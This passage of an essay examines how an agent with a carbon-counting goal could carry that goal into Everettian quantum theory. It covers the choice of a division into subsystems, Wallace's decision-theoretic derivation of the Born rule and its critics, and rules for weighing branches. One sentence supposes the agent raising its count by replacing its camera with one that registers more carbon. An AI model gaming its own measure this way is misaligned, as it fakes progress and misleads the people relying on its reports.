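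There are exceptions, and one of them shows how a second division would affect a counting agent. In the Ising model, a chain of spins in a magnetic field, neighbouring spins interact according to whether they point the same way. We can redescribe the chain using new spins, each of which points up if two neighbouring old spins agree and down if they disagree. The Hamiltonian still involves at most two spins at a time. Suppose the first five of ten old spins point down and the other five point up. An agent that counts the old spins pointing down gets five. An agent that applies the same rule to the new spins gets one, because only one pair of neighbouring old spins disagrees.

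K-locality also differs from locality in space. Soulas and colleagues note that a chain in which each spin also interacts with the one a thousand places away is still 2-local. So even if there were only one K-local division, its parts might not be localized in space.

### Stoica's theorem

Carroll and Singh took the theorem to mean that the energies determine a unique division. Stoica (2022), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, showed that this can't be right. Let S be a unitary transformation that commutes with the Hamiltonian H, so that SHS† = H. If we apply S to a division, or to the position matrices, we get new ones that have the same relation to H. Both therefore satisfy any condition that refers only to H. But S generally changes the state vector, so the old and new structures have different relations to the actual state.

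For the carbon counter, we can replace the utility operator Û by SÛS†. Its value is

Tr(ρSÛS†) = Tr(S†ρS·Û),

which is the ordinary carbon count in a different state, S†ρS. One available S is the operator that carries the world forward by a week. If the box holds ten carbon atoms today and held three a week ago, the replacement operator gives the value 3 today. The new "atoms" obey the same laws as ours, and their histories decohere exactly as well as ours did last week.

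This rival is less troubling than it sounds, because an agent that uses it to plan for a year from now is planning for the ordinary count 51 weeks from now. But infinitely many other transformations commute with H, and most of them aren't shifts in time. They change the phases of the different energy components independently, and the resulting operators count the atoms in states that may never occur.

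Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, counts the ways to divide a quantum system into parts, given its Hamiltonian H. For ten two-state parts, the transformations that leave H unchanged form a family with at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 parameters, while those that leave the division unchanged have only 31. Most of the transformations that leave H unchanged must therefore change the division. The one exception he considers, a division that does not change over time, is physically useless because its parts could never become entangled.

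Stoica (2025), in *The prince and the pauper*, argues that adding the division isn't enough either. His example is an investor who bases his decisions on quantum measurements and ends up rich or poor depending on the results. In the standard model of a measurement, H is proportional to the measured quantity times the momentum of the pointer. Reversing the sign of both leaves H and the division unchanged, but turns a world with one result into one with the opposite result. For a carbon counter with such a detector, H, the division and the state would not determine which pointer direction means "inside". This example is less general than the time shift, because the model includes only the interaction between the particle and the pointer. A real box has walls, and a transformation that swapped inside and outside would probably change the energy of something.

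### Two meanings of "unique"

Soulas and colleagues think Cotler's theorem and Stoica's are both correct but use different notions of uniqueness. Cotler and his co-authors count two divisions as the same if H looks the same in both, while Stoica counts them as different. Cotler's notion would be adequate if only H mattered. Soulas and colleagues agree that the difference can be physical once there is also a state, and they cite Carroll as having overlooked this.

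They then defend a relational view, on which we should compare whole collections, each made up of a state, H and a division. If a single unitary transformation changes all three, all predictions stay the same, so nothing physical has changed. On this view, a division emerges uniquely if some condition relates it to H and the state so tightly that any two collections that meet the condition differ only by such a transformation. They prove that such conditions exist.

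This is a reasonable standard, but by their own mathematics, H and the state seem to contain little without the condition. They show that, apart from a common unitary transformation, the two amount to a list of energies and the weight the state gives to each. These weights never change, because time alters only the phases of the energy components. An agent therefore could not use the list alone to calculate anything that changes over time, such as the number of carbon atoms in a box.

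The central objection in *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (Stoica, 2026) is that if the list described the world completely, the world today would be the same as the world of the dinosaurs. *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (Stoica, 2026) applies this objection to the construction by Soulas and colleagues, which singles out a division by fixing how entangled the state is with respect to it. Because entanglement changes, he argues, the fixed values must either change over time on a precise schedule or refer to one special moment, or else the construction contradicts observation. He compares the construction to claiming that the mass of the electron emerges from a theory after writing the mass in by hand.

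Stoica's objection seems right about where the information comes from, and Soulas and colleagues seem right that one can state this information in purely relational terms. An agent with a goal needs the information either way, and whether we call the resulting division emergent makes little practical difference to the agent. Stoica leaves room for a weaker programme, in which the energies determine the form of the physical laws but not the current state of the world. That programme would not help the carbon counter, whose goal is about what is in the box.

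### A computer search for classical parts

Stoica's rivals are copies of our own objects in a different relation to the state. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) used a computer to search for rivals of a quite different kind. They supplied a Hamiltonian, and the program tried different ways of dividing the world into a system and its environment. It calculated how entangled the system became over time and adjusted the division to keep the entanglement low. A state of the system that resists entanglement is a pointer state, the closest thing in quantum theory to a classical state that persists.

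The reported runs used one two-state system and two two-state environment particles, eight dimensions in total. Runs with up to 64 dimensions gave similar results. The researchers tried four types of Hamiltonian, including random ones, and ran the program roughly a hundred times in each setting. With a given starting state, the program succeeded only where the system and environment didn't interact in the first place. When it could also choose the starting state of the whole world, it found classical parts for every type of Hamiltonian. The solutions fell into five groups.

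| Group | What resists entanglement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | Every state of the system | Needs a special Hamiltonian |
| Block diagonal | A complete set of states | The states never change |
| Approximate energy state | One state, which can change | No complete set |
| "Furnace" | A state, for some environments only | Other environments destroy it |
| Extended coherence | Some states, 10 to 100 times longer than usual | Temporary, and poorly understood |

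Every Hamiltonian has a block-diagonal division, so at least one division always has pointer states. Some Hamiltonians have several kinds of division at once. Adil and colleagues call the resulting sets of worlds "realms" and point out that quantum theory has no measure that ranks one realm above another. The parts also don't have to be local in space. Even with the usual division, an oscillator that interacts weakly with its surroundings has pointer states of definite energy, most of which are spread out.

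It isn't clear how worried the carbon counter should be. Eight dimensions are far too few for anything like an atom in a box, and resisting entanglement is only one aspect of being classical, as the researchers acknowledge. The division that always exists is also the least useful, because its stable states never change. If "ten carbon atoms" were one of them, no action could turn it into "eleven". The search does show that decoherence alone doesn't select a division. But nobody has found a second division of our world that contains things as varied as diamonds and isn't just a transformed copy of the first.

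### What could settle the choice?

The most direct solution is to add positions to the theory instead of deriving them. Stoica favours something like this, since specifying which matrices represent which observables also fixes the division. Adil and colleagues object that assuming locality is hardly different from assuming a particular division. That objection is fair if the aim is to explain space, but it has less force against the carbon counter, whose old goal already mentioned a box in a particular place. If a later theory of gravity did not include space as a basic ingredient, the agent would need a new translation.

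Positions don't settle everything, though. In the three-box example both families concern only where the atom is, and they still disagree. There it helps to require that a history leave robust records in many places that observers can reach. Consider the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 of an atom and one molecule that has recorded its place. With |±⟩ = (|0⟩ ± |1⟩)/√2, this is exactly equal to

(|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩)/√2,

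so the molecule seems to have recorded "plus or minus" just as well. If a second molecule has also recorded the place, the state (|0⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩|1⟩)/√2 becomes

½(|+⟩|+⟩|+⟩ + |+⟩|−⟩|−⟩ + |−⟩|+⟩|−⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩|+⟩).

Now neither molecule alone indicates whether the atom is in |+⟩ or |−⟩, but each still indicates whether it is in |0⟩ or |1⟩, so only the places have several independent records. Touil, Anza and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *Branching States as The Emergent Structure of a Quantum Universe*. If the correlations between a system and its environment have no quantum character, by a standard measure called discord, the joint state must have this branching form.

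This approach assumes that we already know what counts as a separate molecule. The week-old rival also passes the test, because its molecules hold just as many records of last week's atoms. And when the atom in the three boxes is perfectly isolated, nothing records where it was at noon. The guard would then have to accept that there is no answer to whether the box was empty, and decide how to value that.

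The carbon counter could instead choose the division in which its own sensors and memories are classical. Adil and colleagues come close to this idea when they imagine their small worlds as actual particles in a laboratory. All the realms are then equally physical, and the ones that matter to an experimenter are those a probe can interact with. For the carbon counter, the probe is a camera that responds to carbon in the box. The carbon counter's memories must also be stable in the relevant division for it to count anything.

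This assumes that the agent can identify which records are its own. The rival division from last week also contains a camera and a memory, belonging to something just like the agent, and that memory records "three". The agent can't work out from H and the state that it isn't that other one. But classical physics had the same gap. Someone with a complete map of the past and future couldn't work out from it who they are or what day it is, yet people can still act because they can point to themselves and to now. The agent can do the same, provided that it treats "this camera, now" as an extra part of its goal.

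The agent should also refer to the camera it had when it adopted the translation. If "carbon" meant whatever its current sensors registered as carbon, the agent could raise its count by replacing the camera with one that registers more carbon.

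## Why should branches count in proportion to their squared amplitude?

The carbon counter's utility operator averages the counts in different branches by weight. If measurements collapse the quantum state, this average is an ordinary expected value, because the weights are the probabilities of the possible results. On Everett's interpretation every result occurs, so the averaging needs another justification.

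Suppose a machine measures a particle. It puts ten carbon atoms in a box if the result is "plus", which has weight 2/3, and none if the result is "minus". Another machine always puts in six. If only one result occurs, the classical carbon counter chooses the measuring machine, whose expected count is about 6.7. If both results occur, an agent that knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about. One branch will contain a box with ten atoms and the other an empty box. The old utility function values these boxes at 10 and 0 but includes no rule for combining the two numbers.

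Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, distinguishes two problems. The "incoherence problem" is how anyone can treat a result as uncertain when every result occurs. The "quantitative problem" is why that uncertainty should follow the Born rule. The carbon counter doesn't need to solve the incoherence problem, because it only has to make trade-offs between branches, and people make trade-offs between things that both exist, as a parent of two children does. But it needs numerical weights for the branches to choose between the machines.

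### From bets to branches

In 1999 David Deutsch proposed deriving the branch weights from decision theory. In the classical theory, an agent whose preferences between bets satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, must act as if it assigned probabilities to events and maximised expected utility. These probabilities need not match anything in the world. Wallace (2018), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, points out that an agent can assign a 99% chance of heads to an apparently fair coin and still satisfy all the conditions. Most advocates of the theory add a principle that agents should adopt the physical chances when they know them. Deutsch claimed that agents in an Everettian world don't need this principle, because the conditions already require them to weight branches by |α|².

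Barnum, Caves and three co-workers argued that Deutsch's proof was flawed. Wallace replied that Deutsch had assumed Everett's interpretation without making this clear, and that the flaw disappears under that assumption. Deutsch had also tacitly assumed that an agent doesn't care which physical process carries out a given measurement. Wallace's later proof derives this indifference from other axioms.

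In that proof, an act is anything the agent can do, including setting off a machine, and a single unitary transformation represents it. A macrostate is a set of quantum states that look alike on a large scale. A reward is a set of macrostates among which the agent is indifferent, so for the carbon counter all states with ten atoms in the box belong to the same reward. The proof uses ten axioms, four about which acts are available and six about preferences.

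| Axiom | About | In plain words, for the carbon counter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | Acts | For any count, some act leaves that many atoms in the box in all the agent's future branches |
| Branching availability | Acts | For any weights that add up to 1, some act splits the agent's branch into parts with those weights |
| Erasure | Acts | The agent can turn two states with the same count into exactly the same state, by destroying every record of how they differed |
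| Problem continuity | Acts | If an act is available, so are all acts close enough to it |
| Ordering | Preferences | The agent can rank all available acts, with no cycles |
| Diachronic consistency | Preferences | If none of the agent's future selves will prefer plan V′ to plan V, and at least one will prefer V, the agent already prefers the course that ends in V |
| Macrostate indifference | Preferences | Microscopic differences within a macrostate don't matter |
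| Branching indifference | Preferences | A split that leaves the count unchanged in every resulting branch is neither good nor bad |
| State supervenience | Preferences | Only the final physical state matters, however the agent got there |
| Solution continuity | Preferences | If the agent prefers one act to another, small enough changes to the acts don't alter this |

Wallace defends most of the preference axioms by asking what a physically possible agent could do. Branching happens at least trillions of times a second, and nobody can control it, so no agent could act on a preference for more or less of it. Nor could an agent act on preferences that change with arbitrarily small differences between acts. He argues that diachronic consistency is necessary because decisions take time to carry out, and an agent in constant conflict with its future selves could not carry out any plan.

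### The proof on small cases

A machine prepares a particle in the state α|+⟩ + β|−⟩ and measures it. Under act A, it puts one carbon atom in the box if the result is plus. Under act B, it does so if the result is minus. Let |1⟩ be a box with the atom and |0⟩ an empty box. The acts end in these states:

A: α|+⟩|1⟩ + β|−⟩|0⟩

B: β|−⟩|1⟩ + α|+⟩|0⟩

They are different states even when α = β, because the particle still carries a record of which result went with the atom. The agent's future selves can erase this record. Wherever there is an atom in the box, they put the particle into a standard state |s⟩, and wherever the box is empty, into another standard state |s′⟩. This gives:

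A with erasure: α|s⟩|1⟩ + β|s′⟩|0⟩

B with erasure: β|s⟩|1⟩ + α|s′⟩|0⟩

If α = β, the two states are now identical, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between A with erasure and B with erasure. Erasure doesn't change the count in any branch, so by branching indifference the future selves don't care whether it happens, and by diachronic consistency the agent doesn't care now. Therefore A is as good as A with erasure, and B is as good as B with erasure. Since preferences are transitive, A is as good as B. If α and β have the same size but different phases, erasure can remove the phase difference too.

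Act C puts an atom in the box with weight 2/3 and leaves the box empty with weight 1/3. Act D measures a particle, with three equally weighted results, and puts an atom in the box for two of them. In the branch of C with the atom, the agent's future self can make another measurement that has two equally weighted results and doesn't affect the box. C then leads to three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with an atom, as D does. Once any remaining records are erased, the final states are identical, so the agent is indifferent between C and D.

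The agent must also prefer C to an act that puts the atom in the box with a weight of only 1/3. We can arrange the branches so that the two acts differ only in one branch of weight 1/3, which contains an atom under C and none under the other act. The future self in that branch prefers to have the atom, so by diachronic consistency the agent prefers C. This step assumes that the agent cares what happens in a branch of weight 1/3. If it didn't, it wouldn't care what happens in any of three such branches, and so wouldn't care about any outcome at all.

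Splitting branches handles irrational weights without a limiting argument. Suppose one act puts an atom in the box in branches of weight 0.5 and 0.2, and another does so in branches of weight 0.4 and 0.3. In each act, these branches have a total weight of 0.7. Split each branch of the first act in the ratio 4:3 and each branch of the second in the ratio 5:2. Both acts then have atoms in four branches with the same weights, about 0.286, 0.214, 0.114 and 0.086. The same method works for any two lists of weights with equal totals, whether the weights are rational or irrational. Wallace needs the continuity axioms only to rule out infinitely large or infinitely small differences in value, and to cover acts with infinitely many possible rewards.

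Two acts that give each count the same total weight are therefore equally good. To put numbers on the counts, we can assign utilities to a good reward and a bad one, for example 1 to ten atoms and 0 to none. The utility of four atoms is the weight w at which the agent is indifferent between getting four atoms in every branch and getting ten atoms in branches of total weight w and none in the rest. If we replace each count with its equivalent mixture of ten and none and use diachronic consistency again, we find that the agent ranks acts by Σ w(r)·u(r), where w(r) is the weight of reward r and u(r) its utility. Wallace also gives a small model that satisfies all the axioms, so they don't contradict one another.

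Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, checked the mathematics line by line. He found missing hypotheses and some steps that needed repair, but judged the proof mostly correct and found that it doesn't need macrostate indifference. Disagreement about the proof is mainly over its axioms and what its conclusion means.

### What the agent has to supply

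The theorem assumes that the agent can already rank outcomes within a single branch. For the carbon counter, more atoms are better, but this ranking alone doesn't determine u. If u(n) = n, the machine with weights 2/3 and 1/3 is worth about 6.7 and six certain atoms are worth 6, so the agent chooses the machine. An agent with u(n) = √n has the same ranking and also satisfies every axiom. For this agent, the machine is worth about 2.1 and the six atoms about 2.4, so it chooses the atoms.

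The carbon counter's old goal favours u(n) = n, because it made the agent indifferent between four atoms for certain and a fair coin toss between three and five. To keep this utility function, the agent must treat two branches of weight ½ as it used to treat the two sides of the coin. The axioms don't require the agent to extend its goal this way, though it is the obvious way to do so. Wallace says nothing prevents an agent from changing its utility function when it comes to believe in Everett's interpretation.

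The theorem also contains no information about carbon. The same proof applies whether an agent counts all nuclei with six protons or only carbon-12, but the sets of states that serve as rewards differ.

The theorem appears to settle what a superposition of two equally good states is worth. In the two-atom box, the old goal didn't determine the off-diagonal entry w of Û, so it left open the value of (|left⟩ + |right⟩)/√2, one atom spread over the two halves. Under the theorem, w is zero. But Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, shows that this comes from a definition. Wallace represents a reward by a subspace, which contains every superposition of its members, so an agent that is indifferent between "left" and "right" must also be indifferent between either of them and any superposition of the two. An agent with a nonzero w would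 reject this definition, which comes before the axioms.

### Counting branches equally

Many people first think that two branches should each count for half, because each contains an equally real box and nobody in a branch can detect its weight. The carbon counter would then add up the atoms in all the branches and divide by the number of branches.

Suppose a measurement has two results, and the box ends up with ten carbon atoms for one result and none for the other. Counting the branches equally gives an average of 5 atoms. If the agent's future self in the branch with the atoms then makes a pointless measurement with two results, there are three branches, two of them with ten atoms, and the average rises to 6.7. Ten pointless measurements in a row would raise it to 9.99 without adding any atoms to the box. The future self gains nothing from these measurements, so equal counting conflicts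 with branching indifference and diachronic consistency taken together.

The average also changes when nobody does anything, because the number of branches depends on how finely we describe them. We can bring the average as close to 10 as we like by describing the full box's branch more finely, or as close to 0 as we like by describing the empty box's branch more finely. Wallace concludes that there is no such thing as the number of branches in quantum physics, only the fact that some branches exist for each result.

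Equal counting also conflicts with experience. In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) considers a measurement with two possible results, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. Repeating it a hundred times gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. The more likely result comes up between 85 and 95 times, as physicists would expect, in only about two in ten trillion of these sequences, but together they have about 94% of the weight.

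Everett gave a short argument for counting branches in proportion to their weight. Suppose each branch has a measure of importance f that depends only on the branch's weight, and that this measure always equals the sum of the measures of the parts the branch splits into. Then f(w₁ + w₂) = f(w₁) + f(w₂) for all weights. If f is never negative, the only solutions are f(w) = c·w for some constant c, so the measure is proportional to the weight. Equal counting is not a solution because the total goes from 1 to 2 when a branch splits in two. Everett's argument doesn't explain why importance should add up in this way. Diachronic consistency and branching indifference roughly supply that explanation.

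Diachronic consistency alone is enough to exclude other rules. Suppose an agent multiplies each possible count by the square of that count's weight, so that a single atom in a superposition is worth |α|⁴. A measurement with two equally weighted results leaves two atoms in the box in one branch. In the other branch, the agent's future self can choose between one atom for certain and a device that gives two atoms with weight 0.6 and none with weight 0.4. The future self will choose the certain atom, which it values at 1, over the device, which it values at 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Before the measurement, the agent values the plan to take the certain atom at 2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 0.75. The plan to use the device gives two atoms with total weight 0.8, so the agent values it at 2 × 0.64 = 1.28. The agent would therefore have reason to stop its future self from choosing the certain atom.

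| Rule for weighing branches | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|
| Count all branches equally | Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together |
| Use the square of each count's weight | Diachronic consistency |
| Multiply each branch's weight by the agent's own mass there | Diachronic consistency, since the agent wants its future selves in good branches to put on weight and they don't care |
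| Use weights from a state other than the real one | State supervenience, since one physical state can get two values |

The philosopher David Albert suggested the mass rule as a counterexample and didn't mean it as advice.

In 2021, Simon Saunders defended a way of counting branches that agrees with the Born rule and resembles Boltzmann's method of counting the states of a gas. Saunders uses the decoherent histories formalism to divide the quantum state into parts of equal weight, then counts the parts that show each result. If two results have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, parts of weight 1/3000 give counts of 2,000 and 1,000, and parts half that size give 4,000 and 2,000. The counts depend on how finely the state is divided, but their ratio stays 2 to 1.

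This addresses the view that probabilities ought to come from counting something. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that weight matters, because they could ask why the parts must be equal in weight rather than in some other respect. The symmetry argument for two equal branches offers an answer but relies on Wallace's axioms.

### Are the branches already a product of the Born rule?

The philosopher David Baker objected in 2007 that the proof is circular. It assumes a world of branches in which agents place bets, and decoherence is supposed to supply the branches. But decoherence only makes interference small. Physicists ignore the remaining interference because they take a tiny amplitude to mean a tiny probability, which already assumes the Born rule.

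Mandolesi describes what an Everettian world might look like to someone who cannot justify ignoring small amplitudes. Wave packets have tails that reach everywhere, so almost every macroscopic arrangement of matter always exists in some tiny part of the state. Many of these parts have unreliable records of the past and are subject to interference from much larger parts. Reward availability would also be doubtful, because any machine meant to put exactly ten carbon atoms in the box would fail in some tiny part of the state.

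Wallace argued in his 2012 book, without appealing to probability, that such small parts can be neglected because a small change to the quantum state should not drastically alter the structure that emerges from it. Mandolesi replies that this holds in theories we already know to be reasonable, but that it is disputed whether Everett's is one of them. He adds that if we are allowed to neglect small parts at the outset, we could use Everett's own argument and skip the theorem.

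Adlam and Barandes (2026) raise a similar difficulty in *Against Many Worlds*. If parts below some weight don't count as real branches, something has to fix the threshold, and nothing in the theory does. They also contrast dropping a small branch with ordinary approximations. When astronomers treat a slightly flattened planet as a sphere, Newton's theory lets them calculate how much this affects their observations. Everettians can't do the same for a dropped branch until they have connected amplitudes with observations.

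The circularity is a serious problem for the claim that the weights follow from unitary quantum theory and rationality alone. But an agent that only wants a workable translation could accept the premise that branches of extremely small weight matter very little, and still learn something from the theorem. The agent would go from that vague premise to knowing exactly how much every branch matters, including the large ones.

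### Do the axioms require more than rationality?

Mandolesi calls Wallace's rationality axioms "preference axioms" because he thinks calling them rational begs the question. In classical decision theory, one can defend an axiom by showing that agents who follow it tend to do better in the long run. That defence uses probabilities, which the Everettian is trying to derive. Our intuitions about rational choice don't help much either, because we formed them while assuming that the world has only one future.

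Mandolesi thinks erasure conflicts with the physics that produces branches. Decoherence keeps branches apart because records of what happened spread through the environment and survive there, whereas erasure requires two different histories to end in exactly the same state, down to the last photon. Wallace imagines an agent who throws away the measured particle without looking at the result. Since the agent can't control the microscopic details, he argues, all ways of erasing should count as available if any do, and some pair of them will lead to the same state. Mandolesi answers that the surviving traces make such a pair impossible in practice. The proof requires the agent to have preferences about the erasures even if no one carries them out, but an agent with no preferences about physically unachievable acts isn't obviously irrational.

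The argument relies most on the axiom of diachronic consistency, in which Mandolesi finds two principles: an agent should agree with its future selves, and what it wants in one branch should not depend on what exists in the others. He illustrates this with three bets on electron spins, where up and down have equal weight.

| Bet | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| A | Receive $1,000 | Pay $100 |
| B | Receive $1,000 | Nothing |
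| C | Receive $1,000 | Play bet A |

An agent that would rather play A than do nothing must prefer C to B. But C adds branches in which the agent loses $100, and in return it adds only more branches with $1,000, an outcome B already had. The losses might be worth it if the agent had reason to think the $1,000 branches are more numerous or more important under C, but Mandolesi sees no such reason without branch counting or the Born rule.

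This objection is weaker against the carbon counter than against the claim that everyone must follow the Born rule. The carbon counter maximised expected utility before it learned any quantum theory, so its preferences about what happens if a coin lands heads never depended on what it would have got on tails. An agent that keeps this feature and applies it to branches accepts the second principle as part of its old goal. La Mura wanted to explain risk preferences that violate expected utility theory, and an agent with those preferences never had this feature.

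Adrian Kent argued in 2009 that Wallace's whole strategy is incoherent, because it applies a mathematically precise decision theory to branches that are only vaguely defined. Wallace answers that the precise macrostates belong to the model, and that the axioms prevent the agent from caring about anything in the model that the vagueness makes arbitrary. The axiom of branching indifference does this most directly. The vagueness therefore supports the axiom, since a preference that depended on the exact number of branches would depend on nothing physical.

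Kent also argued that the axioms would not be requirements of rationality even if branches were perfectly precise. He described imaginary many-worlds theories in which branches carry weights that play no part in rational choice. These examples are hard to dismiss, because if a theory simply attached a number to each world, it wouldn't follow that anybody should care about the number. A defender of Wallace can say that quantum weights are different because they determine which acts lead to the same final state. In the proof for two equal branches, the states after erasure coincide only if the amplitudes have equal size, whereas a number simply attached to each world would have no such effect. This explains why an agent that accepts the axioms must use the weights, but it gives a reason to accept branching indifference only to an agent that doesn't already care how many worlds there are.

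Wallace's critics also point out that some of an agent's successors will do badly by following the Born rule. He replies that unlucky people exist on any theory. Suppose the British government announces that it secretly selects one person in ten million for surveillance, and does nothing to hide this from the people it selects. Anyone in Britain who finds themselves watched should conclude that the government is lying and watches many more people. If it is telling the truth, five or six people will wrongly reach that conclusion, and everyone knows this in advance.

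Adlam and Barandes don't accept the comparison. Some branches contain people who persistently ignore every rule of good sense and succeed anyway. Adlam and Barandes call these people "Costanza agents", after the *Seinfeld* character who prospers by doing the opposite of what his instincts suggest. A classical adviser can warn that one is unlikely to be such a person, but an Everettian adviser can say only that such branches have little weight, which is a reason to ignore them only if weight already matters. For the carbon counter, "success" is no clearer than "better", since both depend on how it combines the counts in different branches. So pointing to branches where a rule succeeds or fails can't show whether it is the right rule.

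### Caring, and not knowing where one is

The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed in 2004 that an Everettian agent doesn't need to be uncertain about the results. It knows that it will have successors who see each result, and the branch weights measure how much it cares about each successor. This "caring measure" suits the carbon counter, whose goal concerns boxes and not its own future experiences. The carbon counter would value ten atoms in a branch of weight 2/3 two-thirds as much as ten atoms in every branch, without calling any result likely or unlikely.

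People usually decide for themselves what to care about, though, so an agent could ask why it should not care about all its successors equally. Greaves relied on decision theory for the weights' values, so her proposal changes what the weights mean more than why they have those values.

Lev Vaidman identified real uncertainty in the moment just after a measurement. Suppose someone takes a sleeping pill before the measurement, and the result determines which of two identical rooms they wake up in. Both rooms are then occupied. Each occupant can know the complete quantum state without knowing which room they are in, so they can assign probabilities to their own location.

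Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll used this idea in 2014 to derive the Born rule from one main principle, that changes made only to the environment don't affect the probabilities an observer should assign to results elsewhere. The case of equal weights goes roughly as follows. A particle has come out "up" or "down" and a card shows a heart or a diamond, but the observer has seen neither. The state is

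(|up⟩|heart⟩ + |down⟩|diamond⟩)/√2.

Someone now swaps heart and diamond on the card, in both branches, which gives

(|up⟩|diamond⟩ + |down⟩|heart⟩)/√2.

Only the card has changed, so the probability of "up" is the same in both states. Swapping "up" and "down" on the particle and leaving the card alone also turns the first state into the second, so the probability of "heart" is the same in both too. "Heart" goes with "up" in the first state and with "down" in the second, so "up" and "down" must be equally probable. If the amplitudes were unequal, the two swaps would lead to different states and the argument would fail. Unequal weights can be handled as in Wallace's proof, by splitting the larger branch into equal parts.

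Adlam and Barandes object to arguments from symmetry because they think a symmetry is a guide to probability only when it belongs to the process that produces the outcome. A dartboard looks the same after a rotation, but this doesn't help predict where a dart will land if the thrower favours the upper left. On Everett's interpretation, no process selects one of the branches as the observer's own, so they argue that a symmetry of the quantum state has no bearing on what to expect.

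A more practical difficulty is that the carbon counter must choose a machine before the measurement, but the uncertainty begins only afterwards. Vaidman and Kelvin McQueen explain the earlier choice by the agent's concern for its descendants, which seems to bring back something like Greaves's caring measure. It is a further principle that the agent should care about its descendants in proportion to the probabilities they will assign to their own location, though a rather plausible one, since the descendants would otherwise disagree with the choice it made for them.

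### Simply postulating the weights

Everettians can also postulate the |α|² rule instead of deriving it. Collapse theories include the rule among their laws without explaining it, and the philosopher David Papineau has long argued that Everettians shouldn't have to do better.

Adlam and Barandes argue that an Everettian cannot do the same. The theory's basic laws describe only the quantum state and how it changes, while branches and observers emerge from these through decoherence. A basic law can't assign new properties to things that emerge, they say, any more than a chemist could derive tables and chairs from chemistry and then add an axiom that they are yellow. If an Everettian made branches basic, the theory would lose its main advantage of adding nothing to the unitary formalism. They also object that a probability has to be a probability of something. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar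 are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but no probability exists until somebody draws a marble.

Baxter, in a paper dated 2 October 2026, answers them with an explicit version of the postulate. He agrees that the weights alone are not probabilities. His law assigns probabilities to which records an observer's future continuations will carry, not to whether those records exist. All the records will exist, but each continuation will carry only one. He compares this with dealing the four aces to four players. Someone is certain to receive the ace of spades, and each player has a ¼ probability of receiving it.

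Baxter acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the players are different people before the deal, while an Everettian observer is one person before the measurement. He holds that the difference doesn't matter, since each later observer is connected to the earlier one in the same way as the single survivor of a collapse would be. As for the yellow chairs, his postulate adds no physical property to anything. The quantum state already fixes each record's weight, and he postulates only that these weights are probabilities, which answers the worry about adding things to the physics. Whether a probability needs a selection is harder to settle, because Baxter thinks "which record will I carry?" has an unknown answer before the measurement, while his critics would say that the full answer is "all of them, in different branches".

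If Baxter's law is acceptable, the carbon counter's old rule for acting under uncertainty applies unchanged, and the machine with weights 2/3 and 1/3 is again worth 6.7. The agent also has its own reason to accept some law of this kind. It gave up its classical ontology because experiments produced the frequencies that quantum theory predicts. If every sequence of results counted equally, seeing the likelier result 90 times in a hundred, as in Baxter's example, would have been almost impossible, and the evidence would have counted against the theory that led the agent to revise its goal.

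However, an agent can use the weights to judge evidence without using them to decide what matters. Kent argued that the two roles are logically separate. An agent could accept Baxter's law, expect the usual frequencies, and still prefer a state in which every branch has some carbon to one with a higher weighted average amount of carbon. Anyone who wants to rule this out needs an argument about preferences, such as Wallace's.

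## Which old preferences have several readings once every outcome occurs?

An agent that accepts the branch weights still has to decide how to use them. Suppose the carbon counter must choose between two machines. Machine A puts ten carbon atoms in the box on every branch. Machine B measures a particle, then puts twelve atoms in the box on a branch of weight 0.9 and none on a branch of weight 0.1.

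| Rule for combining the branches | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 10 | 10.8 | B |
| Plain mean, each branch counting equally | 10 | 6 | A |
| Worst branch | 10 | 0 | A |
| Best branch | 10 | 12 | B |
| Unweighted total | 10 | 12 | B |
| Does some branch have at least 12? | no | yes | B |
| Weighted mean minus k times the standard deviation | 10 | 10.8 − 3.6k | A if k is above 0.22 |

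The standard deviation measures how widely the counts spread around their weighted mean. For B it is 12 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 3.6 atoms, so a penalty of about 0.22 atoms per atom of standard deviation cancels B's lead of 0.8 atoms.

When there is only one branch, these rules all give the number of atoms in the box, except the rule in the twelve-atom row, which is for an agent that wants at least twelve atoms and gives that agent's old answer. So the old utility function doesn't determine which rule to use.

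A classical agent that doesn't know which state is real averages over the possible states. When it knows that several things are real, such as several boxes, it combines them in whatever way its goal requires. It might add up their contents, want equal shares, or care only that one of them is full. Branches are like possibilities because they have weights and nothing can pass between them, but they are also like boxes because they are all real. So a goal has several readings when it treats possible things and real things differently.

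The plain mean and the unweighted total have a problem because they need a definite number of branches, which quantum theory doesn't supply. Khawaja defends a form of branch counting against this objection in *Conquering Mount Everett*.

Applying the best-branch and worst-branch rules requires knowing which branches exist, but not counting them. Adrian Kent's *One world versus many* (2009) calls someone who follows the best-branch rule a "future self elitist" and someone who follows the worst-branch rule a "Price-Rawlsian", after Huw Price and John Rawls, who judged societies largely by how their worst-off members fare. Kent remarks that both may have difficulty finding their best option, because they have to examine branches of very low weight.

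The difficulty is worse for the carbon counter. No real machine is perfect, so A also leaves an empty box on some branch of tiny weight, and on another such branch stray atoms get in. The worst count is then 0 for both machines and the best count is the same very large number for both, so the agent has no reason to choose either. If the agent ignored every branch with a weight below, say, 0.001, we could make it ignore B's empty branch just by describing that branch more finely, as 200 branches of weight 0.0005. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total weight of each count, and the old goal doesn't determine what the threshold should be.

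### Should the branches share alike?

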